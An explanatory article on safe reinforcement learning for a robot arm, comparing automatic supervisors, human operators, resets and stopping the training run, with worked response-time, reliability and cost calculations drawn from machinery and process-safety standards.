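# Who or what should respond when a learning system breaks a safety constraint: supervisor, human operator, reset or ending the run

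## What happens when a learning system breaks a constraint, and what can respond?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a machine learns by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance and health care among the uses of these methods. Because the machine learns by trying things, it will sometimes commit what engineers call a constraint violation, doing something its designers have ruled out, such as pressing too hard or entering a forbidden region.

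Something has to respond when a learning system breaks a constraint, or preferably just before. An automatic supervisor can check each action and replace unsafe ones. An operator, the person watching the machine, can take over. A reset can return the machine and its surroundings to a safe starting state, from which learning continues. Or the engineers can stop the training run, the entire process of attempts and adjustments through which the system learns.

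### Learning by trial and error

Suppose a robot arm is learning to push a metal part into a socket. Its state at each moment consists of the angles of its joints, the position of the part, and the force at the wrist. Ten times a second it takes an action, which here is a small movement command. Each action is followed by a reward, a single number. The simplest choice is 1 when the part sits fully in the socket and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means changing the policy. In control engineering, whose terms are used in much of the safety literature, the learner is called the "controller" and the world it acts on is called the "plant".

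An episode is one attempt at the task. For the arm, it begins with the part held above the socket and ends when the part is fully inserted or thirty seconds have passed. The learner maximises the return, which is the sum of future rewards. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a learner that finishes in fifteen steps and 0.84 to one that takes seventeen. The difference is small, but it always favours speed, and an arm that inserts a part faster tends to use more force.

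The designers have therefore set two constraints. The force at the wrist must not exceed 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four kilograms, and the arm must stay out of a box-shaped zone around a camera beside the socket.

At the start the policy is close to random, and it improves only through exploration, which means trying actions whose results are still unknown. This exploration is what leads the arm to break constraints. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe the problem for model-free learners, which learn which actions earn reward without building a model that predicts consequences. Without prior knowledge, such a learner will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) make the same point about robots in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement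 Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*. A large penalty for excess force does not solve the problem, because the penalty arrives only after the push, and before the first hard push nothing in the arm's data distinguishes a hard push from a gentle one.

The condition "without prior knowledge" matters because engineers can supply some. They can let the arm make its worst mistakes in simulation, which helps to the extent that the simulator resembles the real setup. They can start from human demonstrations, although a policy copied from a person drifts away from the original once trial and error resumes. A learner that builds a model of the world could in principle predict a disaster it has never experienced. Saunders and colleagues compare it to a chemist who avoids a compound that nobody has ever been exposed to. These methods reduce the number of bad trials, but they don't justify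 assuming there will be none, and those that remain are likely to be the ones nobody foresaw.

How an intervention affects the learner also depends on whether its method is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy methods learn about the same policy that is currently choosing the actions, so data from an older policy, or from a person who took the controls, fits them badly unless engineers correct for the difference. Off-policy methods learn about one policy from actions that a different one chose, so they can use old recordings, a conventional controller's movements or an operator's corrections. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, gives the widely used Q-learning algorithm as an example of an off-policy method.

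### Limits, budgets and harm

A constraint must be measurable to be enforced, so "be careful" is not enough. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated test environments for safe learning, includes the usual kinds of measurable constraint. Its environments assign a cost when the learner hits an obstacle, enters a hazardous region, exceeds a speed limit, rises above a set height, touches the ground with a forbidden limb, or leaves the permitted area. The arm's two constraints are similar.

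How strictly a constraint applies is a separate choice. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common formulations, and the two that differ most are a limit on every step and a budget over a whole episode. A hard limit requires the cost of an action, c, to stay at or below a threshold ξ at every step, with probability 1. A budget requires only that the expected total of c over the episode stay below B. Budgets suit quantities that add up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, which can use energy freely as long as the total does not exceed what the battery holds before the car reaches a charger.

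On the bench, the keep-out zone is a natural hard limit because one collision ruins the camera. Light scrapes against the socket's rim are better suited to a budget, since each wears the metal a little and the socket will survive many.

A limit on expected scrapes, though, doesn't restrict how they are spread across episodes. Suppose the budget allows an average of one scrape in every ten episodes. One policy scrapes the rim once in every tenth episode. Another runs clean for ninety-nine episodes and hits the rim ten times in the hundredth. Both average 0.1 scrapes per episode, so both pass. Episodes with scraping are ten times as common under the first policy, but only the second produces an episode likely to break the socket.

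A third formulation caps the probability that an episode contains any violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that roboticists naturally state many requirements this way, for instance that the chance of a collision during an episode stay below a threshold. They stress that this cap is not equivalent to a budget on the expected number of violations. The chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number, though, so a budget of 0.1 guarantees a chance of at most 10 per cent. That bound can be very loose. For the policy with the one disastrous episode in a hundred, the true chance is 1 per cent.

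A budget on average cost doesn't determine whether the next action is allowed, so some recent work turns the budget into a rule for single actions. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the unspent budget to the state and removes any action that would leave too little to finish the episode safely. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a cost limit for the next action from the unspent budget and the steps that remain. The type of constraint narrows the possible responses, because a hard limit needs something that acts before the step happens, while a budget leaves time for someone to check the count later.

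Counting violations also requires agreement on what to count. If the policy proposes a 60-newton push and a supervisor blocks it, the violation is attempted. If the wrist sensor reads 45 newtons, the violation is actual, and if the part cracks, there is harm. Saunders and colleagues counted attempts in their experiment with human blocking on Atari games because attempts show how the learner would behave without protection, while actual violations show how well the protection works.

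Neither of these always coincides with harm. A spike to 45 newtons lasting a fiftieth of a second may leave no mark, while a part with a hidden flaw may split at 25 newtons even though every constraint is satisfied. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a robot can obey its force and speed limits and still carry a cup to the wrong place. A record with no violations is therefore evidence only about the limits the designers specified.

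### Whether the machine can get back, and when the trouble began

Conventional reinforcement learning algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that some course of action eventually leads from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues point out that many practical applications violate this assumption, since a machine cannot recover by itself from a catastrophe. They cite Moldovan and Abbeel, who in 2012 dropped the assumption and required their algorithm to guarantee a way back to the safe state where it began. The assumption causes no trouble in a simulator, where a restart restores the whole environment, but no command can restore a physical workbench.

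A state is recoverable if the learner can return from it unaided, and irreversible if it cannot. If the part tilts against the rim, the arm can lift it and try again, so the state is recoverable. An irreversible state need not be a disaster. If the part wedges in the socket too tightly for the gripper to pull out, the state is irreversible, even though a person with pliers could free the part in a minute. If a pin snaps inside the socket, the state is also irreversible, and the socket has to be replaced.

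Constraint violations and irreversible failures also don't always coincide. The arm may exceed the force limit by reaching 42 newtons and carry on as before. It may also drop the part behind the bench, which breaks neither constraint but leaves it unable to continue. A designer who monitors only the force limit and the keep-out zone will miss the dropped part, which could easily be the more common way for learning to stall in a long unattended run.

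The timing of a response matters as much as the severity of the violation. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a change of course just before it would prevent it. In Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball, a paddle drifting towards a forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen can move up in time. Losing a point, by contrast, may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames before the ball goes past. They used only locally avoidable catastrophes in their experiments so that the person overseeing the game didn't need to be good at it.

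Both kinds occur on the bench. An arm creeping towards the camera only needs to reverse. But if the part slips a few degrees in the gripper when the arm picks it up, it meets the socket crooked ten seconds later, and no last-moment adjustment of the push will seat it. Easing off will still keep the force under 40 newtons and avert the violation, but the part stays crooked, so the next push can cause the same problem.

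Gao and colleagues observe that a robot inside its position limit may be moving too fast to stop before crossing it. The robot still satisfies its constraint, but no available action can prevent a violation. For this reason, control engineers work with the safe set, the states from which some available action can always keep the system within its constraints.

### Four responses to one bad push

Say the part is tilted on the rim, the wrist reads 34 newtons, and the policy proposes to push harder.

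A supervisor sits between the policy and the motors. Gu and colleagues sort provably safe methods into three designs. Action masking removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses, so only sideways and upward moves remain. Action replacement swaps the proposed push for a safe action, perhaps one from a fallback controller, a simple and trusted program that backs the arm off. Action projection changes the push to the nearest safe one, which here might be a downward movement small enough to stop at 39 newtons. In each case the episode continues without a violation, provided that the supervisor predicts the force correctly, but none of the three designs straightens the part.

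A human operator can see that the part is tilted, which is information the force sensor does not provide. She can press a hold button, steer the arm up, turn the part and hand control back. But when metal presses on metal, the force can rise from 34 to 40 newtons before her hand moves. Gao and colleagues ask for a defined transfer of control and a bound on the delay; if the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait. Here, the arm would need to back off before calling the operator.

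A reset ends the current attempt. A scripted routine lifts the part clear, returns the arm to its starting position and begins a new episode. If the reset starts only when the limit is broken, it comes too late to prevent that violation, though it can prevent further ones in the same attempt. The routine may also fail. If the part has wedged, the arm needs a hard reset, which depends on a person or outside equipment to free the part.

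Ending the run is a response to a different kind of evidence, such as the same jam occurring thirty times in one morning, or the wrist sensor reading 6 newtons while the arm is touching nothing. The faulty sensor is more serious because the supervisor reads it too. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared failure like this can disable the policy and its safeguards together. More blocking and resets would only continue the training on bad measurements.

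### Four things called stopping

Engineers say "we stopped it" about quite different events, and confusing them causes real mistakes.

In Murphy's account, an episode ends when the system enters a terminal state, and a new one may then start from a fresh initial state. In software, nothing more is needed. On a physical test bench, ending an episode only changes the program's records, so the program can end episode 412 and start episode 413 while the part is still wedged in the socket.

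Gao and colleagues summarise the three categories of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled standstill and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled standstill and leaves the power on. The standard generally requires emergency stops to be category 0 or 1. A halt can still be unsafe. A walking robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over, and an arm without brakes may sag onto the part when it loses power. If the power stays on, the arm may hold its position, still pressing on the rim.

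Pausing the run suspends learning and keeps the policy, recorded data and settings needed to continue. Saunders and colleagues, for instance, paused their Atari games to train a program that would take over from the human overseer. With a physical robot, restarting the software is the easier part of resuming. The saved files describe the bench as it was before the pause, and someone may have moved the socket since. Gao and colleagues insist on fresh observations of the robot and its surroundings before anyone reuses the old plans.

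When engineers abandon the run, they do not resume it. They may discard the policy, or go back to an earlier copy and train again with a different reward or a tighter force limit.

Any of these can happen without the others. Problems arise when a red button halts the arm but the training program isn't notified. The program keeps issuing actions, the arm doesn't move, and the data fill up with pushes that appear to produce no force.

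## How fast and how reliable must the response be?

To prevent a violation, a response must finish before the violation happens and work nearly every time it is needed. Engineers can estimate its speed and reliability with simple arithmetic before training starts, and the estimates sometimes rule out a response that seemed sensible.

### Time to violation

The time to violation runs from the first detectable sign of danger to the moment the system breaks the constraint. Noticing the sign, choosing what to do and doing it must all fit inside that time:

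detection time + decision time + action time < time to violation

The action time lasts until the machine has stopped or changed course, so it includes braking. Pressing a button only starts it.

If the arm is 0.2 metres from the keep-out zone around the camera and moving straight towards it at 0.5 metres per second, it will get there in 0.4 seconds. A person may need that long just to react. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 0.4 seconds for a demonstrator's delay in ending a recording, and the demonstrators already had a hand on the controls. At 0.05 metres per second the arm takes 4 seconds, which is long enough for an attentive operator to see the problem and press hold.

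Braking widens the gap between the two cases. An arm that moves at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If it starts at distance d from the zone, the time left for detection and decision is

d/v − v/2a

With braking of 2 metres per second squared, the fast arm leaves 0.275 seconds to decide on a response. The slow arm moves at a tenth of the speed and leaves 3.99 seconds, more than fourteen times as long.

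Contact forces can rise faster still. If each extra millimetre of pressing adds 10 newtons, an arm pressing at 10 millimetres per second goes from 34 newtons to the 40-newton limit in 0.06 seconds. The arm takes only ten actions a second, so a supervisor that checks the force once per action could read 34 newtons at one check and 44 at the next. The supervisor has to predict the force before it allows the push, or read the sensor much more often.

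The other way to gain time is to detect the problem earlier. When a part slips at pick-up, a force sensor detects nothing until the part makes contact. A camera that checks the grip at pick-up detects the slip ten seconds earlier, which gives an operator enough time to turn the part. The camera also raises more false alarms, because some parts that slip a little would have gone in anyway.

The time available to respond can also shrink during training. Because discounting favours speed, a policy that moves slowly towards the socket in the first week may move quickly in the third. A speed cap in the motor controller, where the learner cannot change it, keeps the time available at 4 seconds.

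Resets and stopped runs usually have a different deadline. A reset that begins after a violation has to finish before the next violation in the same attempt. If the part has jammed thirty times in a morning, an engineer may have an hour to decide whether to stop the run.

### A measured time budget

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, worked out a full budget of this kind at Siemens. Their robot, a Unitree G1 walking humanoid, picked up and dropped a small cube in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something broke one of its beams, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop.

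| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects the interruption | 11 ms |
| The controller's input module registers the signal | 4–10 ms |
| The controller completes a program cycle | 15–40 ms |
| The wireless message travels to the robot | 30–39 ms |
| The robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| The robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The worst-case times add up to about 1.1 seconds. The steps before the robot's own movement take at most 0.12 seconds of that, so electronics twice as fast would save only about 0.06 seconds. The stopping time varies because a robot with one foot in the air usually has to put it down before it can stand still.

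The wireless stage can take longer when valid messages stop arriving, because the watchdog timer that halts the robot allows up to 192 milliseconds. If that limit replaces the usual delay, the worst case is 1.27 seconds. The team broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot stood still within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time without falling. Twelve trials are enough to show that the mechanism works, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail.

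### Turning time into distance

Machinery designers convert a stopping time into a distance between the sensor and the hazard. Ding and colleagues use the established formula

S = K·T + C

where S is the minimum separation, K the speed at which a person approaches, T the total stopping time, and C an allowance for how far a hand or arm can reach through the curtain before it reacts. K is 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person and 2,000 for a reaching hand. With T = 1.1 seconds and a walking person, K·T comes to 1.76 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the humanoid's work area. For C they use 8(d − 14), where d is the curtain's detection capability in millimetres. A curtain that detects 30-millimetre objects therefore adds 128 millimetres, for a total of about 1.89 metres.

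ISO revised the standard behind this formula in November 2024. *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaces the 2010 edition, counts T from the triggering of the sensor until the machine has achieved the intended reduction in risk, so slowing to a harmless speed can be enough. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula as S = K·T + D_DS + Z. D_DS now covers the reach past the safeguard, and Z is a margin for such things as measurement error and weakening brakes. Anyone who measures T must use the slowest of ten measurements.

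The new edition also adds a term for a moving hazard. If the humanoid walks towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second for the whole 1.1 seconds, it gets 0.55 metres closer.

The same reasoning gives the distance from the camera at which a supervisor must step in, with the arm's speed in place of the person's. If the supervisor needs 0.15 seconds to detect the approach and command the brakes, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second covers 7.5 centimetres in that time and another 6.25 while braking. The supervisor therefore has to act when the arm is about 14 centimetres from the zone. At 0.05 metres per second it can wait until the arm is less than a centimetre away, so a slower arm can use more of the workspace near the zone.

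### Process safety time

Chemical plants have relied on people as safeguards for decades, but accidents there develop much more slowly. Process safety time is the time between a process going out of bounds and the point where nobody can prevent the accident. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) gives the usual rule that the operator's allowed response time should be at most half the process safety time. It should also exceed 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or 5 minutes if the whole response takes place in the control room.

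Bridges then applies the same three-part sum. He allows 5 minutes for the decision when the alarm is clear and the process is simple, and 10 minutes when the operator has to work out the cause. He gives no credit for responding to a fault that nobody has seen before, because the diagnosis time can't be predicted. Suppose the process safety time is 30 minutes, which allows 15 for the response. An operator who takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 10 to diagnose the fault and 3 to close a valve needs 14 minutes, which just fits. If the valve is stiff and takes 6 minutes to close, the total is 17 and the response doesn't count as a safeguard.

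Detection can easily be the longest part of the response. If operators find a problem only on their rounds every four hours, Bridges sets the detection time at four hours or more. Someone who checks an unattended training bench twice a day can also miss a problem for hours.

These margins are generous because diagnosis is slow and error-prone. Bridges cites nuclear control-room data that suggest a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99 per cent within 40. The slow arm's 4 seconds are enough for an operator who has one button and one thing to watch for, but far too few for her to work out why the arm is misbehaving.

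### Probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective response fails when it has to act. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the analyst starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by this probability for each safeguard that stands between that event and the accident. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) dates the method's general use from a 2001 textbook.

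Mullins (2009), in *Application of LOPA and SIL Assessment to a New COMAH Plant*, works through an example from a plant that recovers flammable gas, where air can leak into the gas and cause an explosion. Based on operating experience, the initial fault was expected once in 100 years. Mullins assumed that the explosion relief panels fail one time in 100, and plant data showed that workers were in the area a tenth of the time. Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 100,000 a year. The company's limit for a catastrophic event was 1 in a million a year, so the oxygen monitoring system could fail no more than one time in ten when needed.

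Instrumented systems are rated at four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and each higher level lowers that range by a factor of ten, so level 4 reaches 0.00001. The oxygen monitor needed only level 1.

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the typical assumption that the operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, list conditions for assuming this rate. The operator should have at least 20 minutes to complete the whole response, though some companies accept 10 or even 5 for control-room tasks. Operators should practise the response about once a year, and they should not be exhausted, since fatigue alone can multiply error rates by as much as 20. Under good conditions, Bridges and Clark expect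 a failure probability of about 0.05, which analysts round up to 0.1.

Bridges's sample calculation starts with a baseline error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by 2 for slight fatigue, by 3 for the lack of a standard for spoken communication, and by 16.5 because the operator practises only twice a year. The result is 0.079, again rounded up to 0.1. These conditions don't describe a person with 4 seconds to respond to a robot in front of her, so for a training bench 0.1 is only a placeholder until someone measures the real figure.

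### Counting the misses

Suppose, for illustration, that the arm trains for 10,000 episodes and attempts a violation in 1 per cent of them, so a response is needed 100 times. An operator who misses 10 per cent of the attempts lets 10 violations through, and a supervisor that misses 1 per cent lets 1 through. If the operator backs up the supervisor and their misses are independent, the expected number of violations is 100 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1.

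Independence is the weak point in that calculation. The supervisor and the operator may both rely on the same wrist sensor, in the operator's case through a number on a screen. If the sensor reads 6 newtons too low, neither will object to a push that breaks the limit. Suppose a tenth of the supervisor's misses have a cause that also defeats the operator. Then 0.1 of the expected 1 miss gets past both for certain. The operator catches 90 per cent of the remaining 0.9, which leaves 0.09, and the total is 0.19. In symbols, with D demands, miss probabilities p for the supervisor and q for the operator, and a shared fraction β, the expected number of misses is

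D · p · (β + (1 − β) · q)

A common choice for β is 0.1. Ding and colleagues use this value for the duplicated parts of their safety chain and call it conservative.

By the same formula, if training cut the operator's misses from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected total would fall only from 0.19 to 0.109, because training doesn't reduce the 0.1 from shared causes. A second force sensor that feeds only the operator's screen would probably help more than another month of drills.

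Process engineers have strict rules about which safeguards count as independent. Bridges requires that no single failure can disable two safeguards, and he includes each safeguard's entire chain, down to the valves and pipes that feed its sensor. An operator whose mistake started the trouble doesn't count as a safeguard against it, because whatever caused the mistake, perhaps tiredness or a bad instruction, is probably still there. Bridges and Clark extend this rule to the whole workgroup, including supervisors, because colleagues come to trust one another and stop checking. They allow exceptions, for example when a repeating alarm reminds the operator in time for a second attempt.

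Under those rules, an engineer who typed the wrong force limit into the supervisor is a poor choice to watch for excess force, because she will compare the readings with the same wrong number.

### When demands come every hour

Process engineers developed these credits for rare events. Ten thousand episodes of up to 30 seconds take at most 83 hours, so the arm's 100 demands come to at least 1.2 an hour, or more than 10,000 in a year of continuous training.

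Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that the general safety standard IEC 61508 distinguishes systems by whether they face more than one demand a year. For systems with less frequent demands, engineers multiply the probability of failure on demand by the demand rate to get the frequency of accidents. Most machinery falls in the high-demand group, for which they use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. HSE similarly warns that its equations for the average failure probability hold only if demands come at most once a year and at most twice as often as the proof tests, the scheduled checks for hidden faults.

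An example shows why the line exists. Suppose an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous movement, breaks on average once in twenty years and a technician tests it every year. A break goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the interlock is out of action 2.5 per cent of the time. With one demand every ten years, that gives one accident in 400 years. With 10,000 demands a year, the same multiplication gives 250 accidents a year. In reality the first accident would reveal the fault and someone would repair it, so accidents can't outnumber breakdowns, which happen on average once in twenty years.

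That ceiling depends on someone noticing the first miss. If the miss is a scrape that nobody records, a failed interlock on the arm's bench could let through about 27 violations a day until the next test. Automatically logging violations with a sensor that the interlock doesn't use mostly solves this problem.

The ceiling also covers only breakdowns. A supervisor whose hardware works perfectly can still misjudge a push because its model of contact forces is poor for tilted parts. The number of misjudgements rises in proportion to the number of demands, however often technicians test the hardware. In the illustrative run, a 1 per cent misjudgement rate produces 1 miss, while breakdowns once in twenty years, each noticed within a day, add about 0.01. Industrial hardware can be far more reliable than that. The Siemens emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use as a reference has about 7 dangerous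 failures per billion hours. For a learner's supervisor, money is therefore usually better spent on improving the model than on buying better relays.

Frequent demands do have the advantage of supplying evidence quickly. If the supervisor stops 300 attempted violations in a row, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of similar attempts. But the policy keeps changing, so later attempts may be of kinds that the first 300 didn't include, and the estimate wouldn't apply to those.

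People respond less reliably when demands are very rare or very frequent. Bridges's practice multiplier falls from 16.5 at two responses a year to about 1 at 250 a year, then rises to about 40 at 10,000 a year. With the other conditions in his sample unchanged, that would make the failure probability 0.19, about twice the usual credit. This applies a rule for plant alarms well outside its intended use, and no single operator would handle every demand, but reliability plausibly falls for anyone who has to respond to the same thing every few minutes.

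### The price of false alarms

A safeguard can also act when nothing is wrong, which Lundteigen and Rausand call a spurious trip. They object that a spurious trip loses production and that the stop and restart can also create hazards. After a false trip of a railway signalling system, staff direct trains by hand for a while and may send two into the same section of track. On the bench, a needless halt may leave a part only partly inserted, and the arm then has to restart from an awkward position.

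Kim and colleagues estimated how much production time is lost when a robot slows or stops for safety. Their robot fitted and soldered cables into electric motors on a working factory line with no fence around it, while workers came and went to load and unload parts. A neural network used laser-scanner data to estimate which space around the robot was occupied. The robot slowed to 70 per cent of normal speed when the network detected something in an outer zone, and stopped when something entered the inner zone.

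The team recorded the production of 10 motors with workers present and replayed the data under different stopping rules. Compared with no interventions, the neural network's rule added 9 per cent to production time. A version whose stop zones grew and shrank with the speed of each part of the arm added 11 per cent. A cruder rule, which stopped the robot whenever the scanner detected anything within 0.2 metres of the table, added 23 per cent. At the robot's normal 159 seconds per motor, the neural network's rule adds about 14 seconds and the cruder rule about 37.

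Ten motors is a small sample. People were also near the robot, so some of the downtime in each figure came from justified stops. More importantly, the replay measured only downtime. A monitor that missed workers would also have scored well, so the 9 per cent is a good result only if the neural network detects people as reliably as the crude rule does. Kim and colleagues describe their monitor as a research prototype without safety certification.

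Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when intervention is rarely needed. If the arm's supervisor steps in needlessly in 2 per cent of the 9,900 harmless episodes, it makes 198 needless interventions against 99 justified ones. The problem grows if the supervisor checks every action. A 30-second episode at ten actions a second involves 300 checks, which adds up to 3 million over the run. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 checks would then produce about 300 false alarms.

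Bridges argues for human response partly on the grounds that an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a pointless shutdown, if she has time to think.

### The expected cost of a response

The quantities in this section combine into one estimate for a whole training run:

expected cost = D · m · L + H · f · c + S

D is the number of violations that demand a response, m the probability that the response misses one, and L the loss from each miss. H is the number of harmless episodes, f the probability of a needless intervention in one of them, and c the loss from each such intervention. S is the loss from keeping the response ready, even if nothing happens. A response that exceeds the time budget has m = 1, however reliable it is otherwise.

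The prices in this example are invented. The arm's operator costs $40 an hour for 83 hours and intervenes needlessly 50 times. The supervisor costs $2,000 to build and test and intervenes needlessly about 200 times. Each needless intervention costs $1 of bench time.

| Response | Expected misses | Total if each miss costs $5 | Total if each miss costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $500 | $200,000 |
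| Operator | 10 | $3,420 | $23,370 |
| Supervisor | 1 | $2,205 | $4,200 |
| Both, with a tenth of causes shared | 0.19 | $5,571 | $5,950 |

If a miss only causes a $5 scrape on the socket, the cheapest choice is to let the arm scrape it. The supervisor saves money only if a miss costs more than about $22. Adding the operator costs another $3,370 and prevents 0.81 misses on average, so it saves money only if a miss costs more than about $4,160. More runs favor the supervisor, because it can be reused while the operator must be paid again for each run.

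An average like this is a poor guide when a miss could injure someone. In that case, designers should first set the highest tolerable accident frequency, as the company did in Mullins's gas plant, and then use cost only to choose among the responses that meet it.

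## When can an automatic supervisor handle it alone?

An automatic supervisor can prevent violations without help if it can measure the danger, predict where the next action leads, and switch to a fallback that still works from the machine's current state. It can easily do this when stopping the arm short of the camera, because the joints' position and speed can be measured and the brakes are simple to model. It is less able to do this when the arm presses a tilted part against a socket, because the force depends on contact details that are hard to predict.

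Where the conditions hold, the main advantage of an automatic supervisor is speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another jet radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

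### Monitor, fallback and switching rule

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial, divides a supervisor into three parts. A fallback policy keeps the system in its safe set, a monitor decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme, or switching rule, overrides the actions the monitor rejects. For the arm, the fallback is a program that brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor predicts whether braking after the proposed movement would still keep the arm out of the camera's zone. If not, the switching rule discards the movement and starts braking.

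The guarantee depends on repeating this check for every proposed action. The arm starts in a state from which braking avoids the zone, and the monitor passes an action only if braking would still avoid the zone afterwards. If the monitor rejects an action, the arm brakes, which the previous check has already shown will avoid the zone. As long as the model of the arm is right, the arm can always avoid the zone by braking, however bad the proposed actions are.

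This argument does not depend on how the policy works, so engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the main controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This matters a great deal for a learner, whose policy may change thousands of times in one run.

### The safe set

A state can satisfy every constraint and still lie outside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but cannot stop in time.

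Let d be the arm's distance from the keep-out zone, v its speed towards the zone and a its braking rate. The constraint is d ≥ 0. Since braking takes a distance of v²/2a, the safe set is

h(d, v) = d − v²/2a ≥ 0

At 0.5 metres per second the arm needs 6.25 centimetres to stop, so a supervisor that waited until 5 centimetres would act too late.

The safe set depends on the fallback as well as the machine. If the fallback braked at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 12.5 centimetres to stop, and the supervisor would have to step in twice as far out. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve, given the limits of the motors.

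### Switching to a fallback

In a simplex design, the supervisor hands control from the learner's policy to a complete fallback controller. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the rule in this form:

action = the policy's action, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; the fallback's action, otherwise

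Suppose the arm is 10 centimetres from the zone, moving at 0.5 metres per second, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. The supervisor checks ten times a second. By the next check the arm would be 4.5 centimetres from the zone, moving at 0.6 metres per second, and it would need 9 centimetres to stop. That would make h negative, so the supervisor brakes instead. If it keeps braking, the arm stops 3.75 centimetres short of the zone.

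Machines that have to balance need a different formula. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the safety margin 1 − sᵀPs, where s is the state measured from the balanced position and P is a matrix that engineers compute beforehand from a model of the machine and its fallback controller. The margin is 1 at perfect balance and 0 on the edge of the region within which the fallback controller can keep the machine. The policy keeps control while the margin stays above a chosen threshold.

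The threshold must leave the fallback enough strength to recover. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, supervised simulated learners that balanced a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and drones. Their fallback pushes back in proportion to the tilt. With a gain of K, it calls for more than the motor's maximum, u_max, once the tilt exceeds u_max/K. The supervisor predicts the tilt at the next decision as

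q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈

where q is the present tilt, q̇ and q̈ its rate of change and acceleration, and τ the time until that decision. It switches when the prediction passes a threshold set below u_max/K. On the pendulum the gap between the two was only 1.9 degrees.

Writing down a safe set gets much harder with many joints and moving obstacles. The supervisor can instead predict the effect of one policy action, simulate the fallback from there, and accept the action only if every simulated state satisfies the constraints. For the arm at 0.6 metres per second, that means simulating 0.3 seconds of braking. Hamilton and colleagues note that simulation takes more computation than evaluating a formula, but engineers don't have to describe the safe set, which is hard to do without making it too small.

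Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a strict automatic supervisor for robots near people. At each time step, the supervisor plans one step of the intended motion followed by a complete emergency stop. It then calculates every position the robot could occupy during this plan, allowing for disturbances, measurement errors and delays, and every position the obstacles could reach in the same time. If the two sets never overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the test.

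### Correcting the action as little as possible

Full braking is a blunt answer to a movement that was only slightly too fast. A barrier filter instead finds the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the safety margin from shrinking too quickly. A common form is

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where u is the action, ḣ the rate at which the margin h changes, and α a constant that sets how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. When h is large, the constraint allows a fast approach. When h reaches zero, it allows no further loss.

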